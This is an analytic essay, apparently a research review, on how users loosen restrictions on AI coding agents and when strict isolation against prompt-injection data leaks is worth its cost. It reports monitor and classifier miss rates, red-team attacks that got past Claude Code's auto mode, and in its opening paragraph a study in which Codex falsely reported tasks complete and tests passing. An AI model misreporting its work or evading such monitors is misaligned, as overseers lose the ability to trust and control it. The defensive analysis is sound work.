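An experiment with coding agents comes closer, although it mainly tested written rules. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave agents a one-page rules file and placed a gate in front of a simulated online service to block forbidden requests. With the rules file, the command-line version of Codex scored 67.7% on hidden tests, down from 99.0%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

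Agents behind the gate attempted a forbidden request in only 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all five. It can't have prevented much work in those tasks, but the tasks seldom gave the agents a reason to make such a request. Dhuri ran the agents behind the gate both with and without the rules file, so blocked requests can't explain the fall in Codex's score.

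## Do users keep the restrictions on?

The losses described so far occur while the restriction stays in force, and users can avoid some of them by giving up some protection. They may approve requests without reading them, which leaves the limit in place but makes their own check worthless. They may loosen the rules so that a whole class of actions no longer needs a request. They may also switch to an unrestricted mode or a different tool, where the agent faces far fewer barriers to reaching the outside. Trębacz and colleagues report all three among users of OpenAI's Codex and blame frustration with its default limits, but they give no counts.

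### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has the most detailed usage figures. It explains why the company was replacing most approval requests in its coding agent with "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether an action may run. Anthropic therefore had a reason to pick figures that make human approval look weak. The figures also have different denominators, so they can't be added up or compared directly.

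| Figure | Share of what | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts for single actions | Most were probably for safe, routine commands |
| 61% approved | Plans the agent presented for approval | A user may reject a harmless plan just because they want something else |
| 49.5% had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt | Active users of the command-line version, June 2026 | Rules range from narrow to unlimited |
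| 62% had used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | "Users", with no further definition | Doing either of these once is enough |
| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | Frequent users count many times |

Anthropic infers from the gap between 97% approval for single requests and 61% for plans that people think about plans but click through single requests. This is plausible, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if only one in 50 were harmful. At OpenAI, the model that reviews Codex's requests examined each of 720 requests and approved 713. The rise to 97% from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 also may not mean that people have become less careful, since a change in which actions trigger a prompt could also have caused it. Testing whether people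 read the requests would require showing them requests they should refuse.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid professional testers would approve a dangerous command. The testers were hired through a research vendor for a coding study and worked in an environment built for it, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

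| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The share that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

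Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. If Anthropic placed the commands at random, the fall reflects fatigue or habit. But if the sessions with more than 50 prompts belonged mostly to people who click quickly, some of the fall reflects how those people already behaved. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear.

The artificial setting could have made the testers careless, since they had nothing of their own to lose and paid testers have a reason to finish quickly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, and 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may likewise have approved a dangerous command because they assumed it couldn't hurt anyone in a test environment. Knowing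 they were being evaluated probably made them more careful. The rate in ordinary work could therefore be well above or below 13.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the commands would have sent data out, so there is no separate figure for exfiltration.

Even with those doubts, the result counts against Kolluri and colleagues' assumption that a person who must approve every consequential action will stop the ones an attacker caused. It also suggests that having an agent ask less often has limited benefit, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could have set in.

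People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action refused those seven 59.6% of the time and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

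Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 requests, written in plain language that stated the data, recipient or amount, and they only had to supervise. The testers had to write code and decipher commands. The unwanted actions also differed, as most of those in Yan's study were overhelpful rather than clearly dangerous. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Twelve let it read private messages, which no task required.

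### What developers say about their own approvals

Surveys can show which requests people approve with little scrutiny, but not how many attacks they would miss. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. They most often named access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), and least often named reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). These developers therefore seem to check access to secrets more closely than the connections that could send those secrets out.

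Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because an upload leaves no trace in the finished program.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who approve freely may run into more incidents, so the gap doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

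In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were describing their own habits. One of the 18 practitioners they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

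Users who read every request can still miss what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run a project's setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Requests that gave the user too little information played a part in 31 of the reports.

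### Loosening the rules

A person who approves without reading can still notice something odd and refuse. A standing rule removes that chance, because the request never appears.

In Anthropic's data, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by hand, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter, such as the program that runs Python scripts. An interpreter can delete files or open network connections, so Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. It is not quite clear whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with practically no limits.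 If they are of the rule-writers, about 24% of active users did so. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in OpenAI's internal traffic, where "a sizable minority" of Codex users had allowed every command that starts Python.

The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it combines two different choices. Someone who once chose "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts the same as someone who never sees a prompt. The 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode is better evidence of a habit, although it doesn't show how many people have that habit. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, so some of them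 had probably stopped approving actions in advance and watched the agent work instead.

A session in bypass mode isn't always unprotected, either. A developer who runs the agent in a container with a strict firewall may turn the prompts off because the firewall protects better than they do. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 25% had this kind of protection. Bypass mode is riskier on an ordinary computer. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had set the agent to act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. All the reports describe cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often that choice ends badly.

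Users can also grant broad permissions temporarily. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a choice between approving an action once and approving that type of action for the rest of the session. Approving it for the session saves as many repeated clicks during that session as a permanent permission would, but the approval expires when the session ends.

All of Anthropic's figures on rules and bypass mode predate a large change in the product. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again if the user switches to another mode. Anthropic has in effect stopped asking people about most actions and now relies on a classifier to catch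 the dangerous ones. It designed the classifier never to approve an action it recognises as exfiltration, so a user who wants to send the data out anyway must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Moving to an unrestricted tool

When a company restricts the AI tools it provides, employees can open personal accounts elsewhere. Network logs measure this better than surveys, which depend on what people admit.

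Netskope, which sells software that monitors and filters companies' network traffic, publishes figures from its customers' logs. In the year covered by its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report*, the share of workplace AI users who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47%, and the share who used company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share who switched between personal and company accounts rose from 4% to 9%, which Netskope takes as a sign that company accounts still lack some convenience or features that people want.

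The improvement has since stalled. Lagonsin (2026), in *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*, reports on newer logs from June 2025 to July 2026.

| Share of workplace AI users | 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* | Newer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal apps only | About 38% | 30% |
| Both personal and company-managed | 9% | 14% |
| Any personal use | 47% | 44% |

Fewer people now rely on personal apps alone, but more of those with a company account also use a personal one. Unapproved use stopped falling around March 2026 and then began to rise slightly. The two sets of logs may cover different customers, so small differences between the columns mean little.

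Surveys give higher numbers but are weaker evidence. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that two-thirds of workers use AI tools their employer hasn't approved. Palo Alto Networks' *Confronting the Risks of Shadow AI With Endpoint Application Control* cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure includes organisations that only suspected it, and Palo Alto Networks sells a product to address the problem.

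None of these figures show that restrictions drove people away. An employee may use a personal account because they already had it, or because the company offers nothing. The figures also cover AI apps in general, mostly chatbots, where the usual risk is that a person pastes in something confidential, rather than that an agent reads a malicious email and sends data out. Still, the 14% who use both kinds of account have an approved tool and go elsewhere for part of their work, which is consistent with restrictions sometimes preventing the approved tool from doing the job.

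### How often do people leave strict isolation?

The Claude Code figures concern permission prompts. They don't show how many people had the tool's network sandbox on or how many turned it off after trying it. Someone can approve every prompt without reading it and still work behind a firewall that blocks unknown addresses. There is much less evidence on people who stop using strict isolation.

There seem to be no published figures on how many people have turned on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode or how long they leave it on. It would be the clearest case to study, since it is a single switch. OpenAI presents it partly as a setting for particular moments, so many people might switch it on and off.

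The closest evidence for coding agents is OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, in which about 7% of actions needed to go outside the sandbox. Not all of these were requests for network access, so the share that needed the network could be well below 7%. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a review can also concern a file edit outside the permitted folders, a call to a connected app or a visit to a new website. Each exception applied to one action, and the sandbox stayed on for the rest.

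The snapshot leaves out people who abandoned the sandbox by giving Codex full access to the computer. Trębacz and colleagues mention this risk but don't say how common it is. They report that by April 2026, most of the text Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI came from sessions in which a second model reviews exceptions to the sandbox, so the sandbox was on for most of that work. But OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and the figure measures the amount of text processed rather than the number of people.

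Evidence on company bans is also weak. AI browsers are web browsers with a built-in agent, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports Gartner's advice that organisations with a low tolerance for risk might have to block them for the longer term. The advice doesn't show how many companies followed it. Bans on coding agents appear to be uncommon, or at least ineffective. In the newer Netskope logs that Lagonsin reports, 75% of organisations had people using Claude Code and 58% had people using Codex, up from under 1% for each a year earlier. These logs don't show whether the employer approved the tool or whether the sandbox was on.

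### Where the limits hold

Users can't easily drop a restriction that someone else controls. Lockdown Mode and GitHub's firewall have central settings, and administrators can also fix Claude Code's default mode for everyone or disable auto mode. Anthropic says the health technology company Garner Health used such settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. This example involves central control of a classifier rather than a closed network.

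Blocking unwanted AI apps at an organisation's network seems to work fairly well, judging by Netskope's logs. Nine in ten organisations were blocking at least one AI app that employees were trying to use, and the average organisation was blocking ten. Over a year, the number of AI apps that Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600, but the average number in use at an organisation rose only from 6 to 8. In the top 1% of organisations, where Netskope says controls are laxer, the number rose from 47 to 89. Differences in size or type of business may explain part of this contrast, and most new apps would never have spread widely anyway. Blocking an app is simpler than controlling what an approved one may send, and half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps.

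Many individuals also say they accept firm limits. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers restricted what their agents could access. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked, 61.7% would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never grant access to email or other personal information, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission for anything. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, so users may have little objection to a read-only restriction.

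But people may be less firm when a request arrives. Yan had 35 other participants write standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. They were strictest about private data, but even there only 10 of the 35 chose "never". When the agent later asked the 23 who had chosen "ask" whether it could read private messages, 17 agreed. This group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, a smaller share than participants who had no rules and decided on each action as it came up. Some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

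*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a few engineers who use different limits for different work, though these are anecdotes from customers that Anthropic chose to feature. At the robotics company Nuro, engineers hated approving every action, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip the checks altogether. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, normally uses auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Gusto also sends the traffic between its agents and their connected tools through a central gateway that limits what they can do, whichever mode an engineer picks. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages, emails or anything else that communicates with another person, so his agent can't send these on its own, though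 it can research and write code for hours without a permission prompt.

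## When is strict isolation worth its price?

Magnussen's agent can't message anyone without his approval, and a classifier checks most of its other risky actions. If Garner Health closed more outbound channels, the agent would fail more tasks. The company would also pay for more computing, and someone would have to write and maintain the rules. The benefit would depend on how many leaks the classifier already stops.

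### Computing

Vendors charge for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Foerster and colleagues counted tokens for three isolated agents on 17 of their desktop tasks. The costs below are their totals divided by 17.

| Agent | Tokens, relative to the undefended agent | Added cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One upfront plan | 1.88 times | $0.32 |
| Upfront plan, cross-checked by other models | 6.57 times | $1.08 |
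| Planning one step at a time | 29.6 times | $4.47 |

With an upfront plan, the agent calls the planner once per attempt and never sends it the growing record of screens and clicks. The agent therefore reads only about 64% more text than the undefended agent. But it writes about 35 times as much, because the plans run to hundreds of lines and the quarantined model describes each screen in words. Vendors usually charge several times more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, so the bill probably rises by more than the 1.88 figure implies.

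The step-by-step agent calls the planner again before every action and sends it the whole history each time. If each step adds t tokens to the history, then over n steps the planner reads

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2.

That is 120t for 15 steps and 2,485t for 70, the most calls this agent could make. The undefended agent also rereads its history, but it stopped after 15 steps and didn't need separate calls to describe the screen and check the description. Despite the extra reading, the step-by-step agent completed about as many tasks as the one with upfront plans.

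The cross-checks are meant to stop branch steering through false content on the screen. One extra model compares the quarantined model's report with the web page's underlying structure, and another compares it with the screenshot. The checks more than tripled the token count and didn't work very well. They stopped 3 of the 17 harmless tasks as suspected attacks and caught only 5 of 10 attempts to disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice.

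The isolated agents had up to five attempts at each task. Foerster and colleagues don't say how many the undefended agent had, so extra attempts may account for part of each ratio. The dollar figures leave out the cost of running the screen-reading model, which ran on the researchers' own machines.

Newer figures are lower. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) added labels and hidden variables to a web browsing agent and ran it with five current models. The average task cost $0.37 to $1.42 with this defence, depending on the model, and $0.17 to $0.66 without it. The agent called its quarantined model only one to three times per task. These estimates are based on the full price for every input token, so vendors' discounts for repeated text would lower both ranges.

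Isolation also slows agents down. *ToolFence* (2026) reports a test of 200 AgentDojo cases in which the undefended agent took 6.3 seconds on average and CaMeL took 81.7, about 13 times as long, mainly because CaMeL repeatedly generated code. *AttriGuard* (2026) found CaMeL 10 to 100 times slower than an undefended agent, though with older models and under attack.

Checking tool calls against rules takes much less computation than hiding text from the planner. ToolFence compares most tool calls with a list of expected ones and consults a model only about the rest, which took 10.3 seconds. The system in *Kairos* (2026) also settles most decisions without a model, and it used 17.7% more tokens on ordinary runs. CaMeL, which hides text from the planner, used about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an ordinary agent. So a company that only needs to keep a hijacked agent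 from acting, and doesn't mind the planner reading the attacker's text, can isolate the agent with much less computation.

### Writing and maintaining the rules

Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's documentation uses the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on a public code project. Anyone can file a report, and an attacker files one with a hidden instruction to read the project's password file and post it as a comment. The developer has to make a decision about each of the agent's four tools:

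- The tool that reads reports labels each one as untrusted, and as public or private depending on the project.
- The tool that reads files labels their contents as private.
- The tool that posts comments accepts only public content.
- The tool that changes files refuses to run once the context is untrusted.

Connecting the labels to the agent then takes a few lines of code. A hijacked agent can still open the password file, but doing so marks its context as private, so the program blocks the comment or asks the user.

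The code is short, but the developer has to know where each tool's data comes from and who may see it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the announcement from May, said that FIDES treated a tool without a label as trusted and public. According to the current documentation, unlabelled results default to untrusted and public. This is safer against injected commands, but it doesn't protect secrets. If the developer forgot to label the file-reading tool, FIDES would treat the password file as public and let the comment go out.

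Microsoft also provides a dry-run mode, which tracks the labels and records what the rules would have blocked. Microsoft suggests enforcing the rules once the share of false alarms is acceptable. Someone has to read the records and correct the rules, and presumably do so again when the tools change.

The work grows with the number of tools. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers. For each tool on a new server, the labelling gateway in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* requires a developer to specify the structure of the tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write a rule or choose a built-in one. A server with 20 tools therefore requires up to 60 of these steps.

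The program can derive crude rules from the marks some servers already put on their tools, which show whether a tool is read-only, is destructive or reaches the outside world. It can always allow a read-only tool that contacts nobody outside, and always ask about a destructive one. Some rules also don't need editing when circumstances change. Microsoft's example for its Teams chat program looks up a channel's current members before each message, so the rule still works after a member leaves.

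But crude labels cause errors of their own. GitHub's server labels everything in a private project as trusted, so if an employee pastes a customer's email into a private bug report, an instruction hidden in that email would count as trusted. In addition, GitHub's command-line agent so far enforces these rules only for selected tools from GitHub's own server.

In the design by Zverev and colleagues for browsing agents, the operator of each trusted website does much of the labelling, marking which parts of a page come from outsiders and who may read the private parts. They compare this with the accessibility information that many sites already provide. But the agent's user gets most of the protection, so operators may have little incentive to do the work. The user also has to keep a list of trusted sites, and the program treats the user's private data on any unlisted site as public.

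Allowlists are tedious to maintain. According to Vorwerck, Magnussen said that at Garner Health this meant repeatedly editing lists of approved commands by hand, and that the agent's combined commands were still rejected.

There seem to be no published figures on how many hours any of this takes. The cost per task depends heavily on how many tasks a company runs. If setting up and maintaining the rules costs $5,000 a year, that is 10 cents per task for a company that runs 50,000 tasks a year and $10 per task for one that runs 500.

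### A classifier instead of a closed channel

The main alternative to strict isolation is to leave the channels open and have a model review the agent's actions. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code works this way. Reading files and editing the current project need no review. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted in them can't influence it directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, because they might lead it to a bad decision.

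This alternative costs little to run, since Anthropic no longer charges subscribers on most Claude Code plans for the classifier's tokens. It also takes little work to maintain, since customers can start with the default rules.

Anthropic has published several error rates. The table's first three rows come from its March 2026 account, and the last two from its August announcement.

| Test | What Anthropic reports | Result |
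|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Attempts missed | 5.7% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Actions missed | 17% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Attacks missed | 7% |
| 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten attempts each | Attacks that succeeded | 0 of 720 |

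With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that took 100 actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. A false alarm is usually a minor inconvenience, because the agent receives the classifier's reason for refusing and tries another way. It stops to wait for a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

The 5.7% is the share of an agent's attempts to send data out that are missed, not the share of sessions that leak. The fast filter alone missed only 1.8% of these attempts but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic added the second look to cut false alarms to about a twentieth of that level, and accepted about three times as many missed leaks.

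The 17% miss rate comes from cases where agents were trying to help and went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The 7% comes from a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks included data exfiltration and other failures, so the figure isn't comparable with the 5.7%. The miss rate was 12% before Anthropic improved the classifier. The 7% combines attacks Anthropic had seen by then with attacks it hadn't. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates of its own,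 but describes a difficulty that any such classifier faces. With too little context it can't judge an action, and with more context it becomes slower, more expensive and easier to attack.

The 720 attempts tested the whole system, so an attack succeeded only if the injected text fooled the agent and the resulting action got past the classifier. Trajectory Labs, which ran the test, found no successes against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the same models without auto mode had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The classifier therefore had almost nothing to stop, and the result is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model. Repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent, and if only the 72 scenarios are counted, the true success rate could be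 as high as about 4%.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewing model had more attacks to stop. When Codex had full access to the computer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% under Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

These rates fit together as a chain:

leaks per task = attacks per task × share that fool the agent × share the classifier misses.

If the second term is 0.09% and the third is 5.7%, about one attack in 20,000 would cause a leak. But multiplying them assumes that the two defences fail independently, and an attacker can look for an attack that defeats both. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that gets past auto mode about 80% of the time. The agent didn't follow any hidden instruction, so the attack wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, and the 720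 attempts wouldn't have covered it.

### Does a classifier make people more productive?

Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Anthropic presents this as a benefit of interrupting people less often, but the figure is a correlation. Developers who already run several agents at once have the most reason to turn auto mode on, and they would probably produce more pull requests anyway. Teams may also have adopted it along with a newer model, and part of the increase could come from people making smaller pull requests. A randomized experiment would separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

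There is better evidence that people get interrupted less. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, and Auto-review leaves the sandbox on. A classifier can therefore eliminate many approvals without closing a channel, so not all of the reduction counts as an advantage of isolation.

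### A break-even rule

Suppose that isolation costs W in lost work, C in extra computing and U in upkeep per task, and saves approvals worth S. Let p be the average number of leaks it prevents per task, and L the loss from one leak. Isolation pays when

p × L + S > W + C + U.

The break-even rate is therefore

p = (W + C + U − S) ÷ L.

The following amounts are only an illustration:

- $2.00 of lost work, if an average task is worth $20 and isolation makes the agent fail one more task in ten.
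- $0.20 for computing, the gap between the cheapest protected and the cheapest unprotected agent in Zverev and colleagues' tests.
- $0.10 for upkeep, or $5,000 spread over 50,000 tasks.
- $0.15 in saved approvals, or nine seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour.

Isolation has a net cost of $2.15 per task. If a leak costs $100,000, isolation has to prevent about one leak per 46,500 tasks to break even. For a company that runs 50,000 tasks a year, that is slightly more than one leak a year.

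Lost work makes up most of the cost, so whether strict isolation is worth it depends mainly on which design and model the company uses. Each row below changes one input.

| Change | Leaks isolation must prevent |
|---|---|
| None | One per 46,500 tasks |
| Task losses of 1.57 points, as with Secure-CUA | One per 215,000 tasks |
| Task losses of 34 points, as with FIDES and GPT-4o | One per 14,400 tasks |
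| Computing at $4.47, as with step-by-step planning on a desktop | One per 15,600 tasks |
| A leak that costs $10,000 | One per 4,650 tasks |

Isolation is easiest to justify where the last number is large, because even a rare leak then pays for it.

The number of leaks isolation would prevent is the hardest input to estimate. If one task in 1,000 exposed the agent to a serious attack, isolation would break even when about 2.2% of attacks succeeded. It would clearly be worthwhile at the 19.03% success rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, which would mean a leak about every 5,300 tasks. It would clearly not be worthwhile at the 0.09% measured for the Claude models without auto mode, which would mean a leak about every 1.1 million tasks.

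The figure of one in 1,000 is a guess. Google searched the public web for known patterns of prompt injection. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google found mostly pranks and experiments that didn't use the more advanced published techniques, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search couldn't find new patterns, and it didn't cover email, where an attacker can choose the victim.

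### A hospital, a software team and a casual user

According to IBM's yearly survey, a data breach costs an average of $6.6 million in healthcare and $5.5 million in the technology industry (Infosecurity Magazine, *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*). The table uses those two figures, and its other amounts are invented to show how the answer changes.

| Per task | Hospital | Software team, approving by hand | Software team, using a classifier | Casual user |
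|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Computing | $0.40 | $0 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Upkeep | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Saved approvals | $0.60 | $3.00 | $0 | $0.05 |
| Net cost | $3.30 | −$1.00 | $2.00 | $0.70 |
| Loss from one leak | $6.6 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | $500 |
| Leaks isolation must prevent | One per 2 million tasks | None | One per 2.75 million tasks | One per 700 tasks |

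The hospital's agent reads letters from outside and has access to patient records. If a leak costs $6.6 million, isolation is worth having even if it prevents only one leak in two million tasks. But that figure is an average for whole breaches, which may expose thousands of records, and leaking one patient's letter would probably do far less damage. If a leak costs $50,000, isolation has to prevent one leak in every 15,000 tasks to break even. The hospital's own losses also leave out much of the harm to the patient, so a calculation based only on fines and clean-up costs would undervalue isolation.

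The software team uses a sandbox with a closed network, which needs no extra model calls. If the programmers currently read and approve every command by hand, the sandbox saves them more time than it takes, so it is worth using even if nobody ever attacks. If they approve commands without reading them, the sandbox saves less time, but there are more leaks for it to prevent.

A team that already uses a classifier gets much less from the sandbox, because the classifier has already removed most of the interruptions and stops most of the leaks. If it misses 7% of leaks, the sandbox can prevent only that 7%. To break even, the sandbox would then need a leak rate, without either defence, of about one in 190,000 tasks instead of one in 2.75 million.

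The casual user plans trips and looks up recipes. At ten tasks a day, isolation would have to prevent a leak about every ten weeks to break even, which is implausible. This agrees with OpenAI's advice that most people don't need Lockdown Mode. Isolation is easier to justify if the user gives the agent their tax records or access to a bank account. At $20,000 per leak, it breaks even if it prevents one leak per 29,000 tasks, and the user can turn it on for only the tasks that involve this data or access.

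A company can also decide task by task whether to isolate an agent. Microsoft advises developers not to use FIDES if all of an agent's data comes from one trusted source and goes to one trusted destination, or if the agent has no tools that could do harm. Isolation would prevent no leaks in those cases, so it isn't worth any cost. The break-even rule also relies on average losses, which suits a large company that can absorb a leak. A small firm that one leak would bankrupt has reason to pay more than the break-even price, just as people pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires.

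### Known attacks and new ones

As models improve, isolation prevents fewer leaks because fewer attacks succeed. Classifiers improve too, as the re-test by Apollo Research showed. If the only attacks were the ones researchers have tested, a company that uses the most resistant models could reasonably leave its channels open for most work. But better models also lose fewer tasks when they work with hidden data, so the benefits and drawbacks of isolation are both shrinking, and it isn't obvious which are shrinking faster.

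Tests of models and classifiers can't show how they would handle an attack nobody has thought of, but Zverev and colleagues tested their agent in a way that doesn't depend on the quality of the attack. For most of their 56 attacks, they assumed that the attacker fully controlled any model that had read the attacker's text, and they replaced its output with whatever would do the most damage. With each of the five models tested, no attack succeeded against the isolated agent, while more than half succeeded against the undefended one. Isolation therefore still protects the agent if the model's own resistance fails completely, though the result doesn't predict how often real attackers would succeed.

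The protection required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed a user who always judged those requests correctly. The labels record which websites may receive data but can't always distinguish between people on the same site, so a private message could still reach the wrong user. A wrong label or an incomplete allowlist check would also leave a way for data to get out. But the owner of a system can look for such mistakes before an attack, whereas nobody can list in advance every text that might fool a model. Willison agrees with Rehberger that people should run unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access if an attacker might target them.

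New attacks also make averages less reliable. Once attackers find a technique that works against a model, it can work against everyone who uses that model until the vendor fixes the flaw. Suppose the company with 50,000 tasks a year has no leaks in ordinary months. Then attackers find a technique that works 80% of the time, one task in 1,000 encounters it, and the vendor takes a month to fix the flaw. The company would have about three leaks that month and lose roughly $330,000. Isolation at $2.15 per task costs the company $107,500 a year, so it would break even if such a month happened about once every three years.
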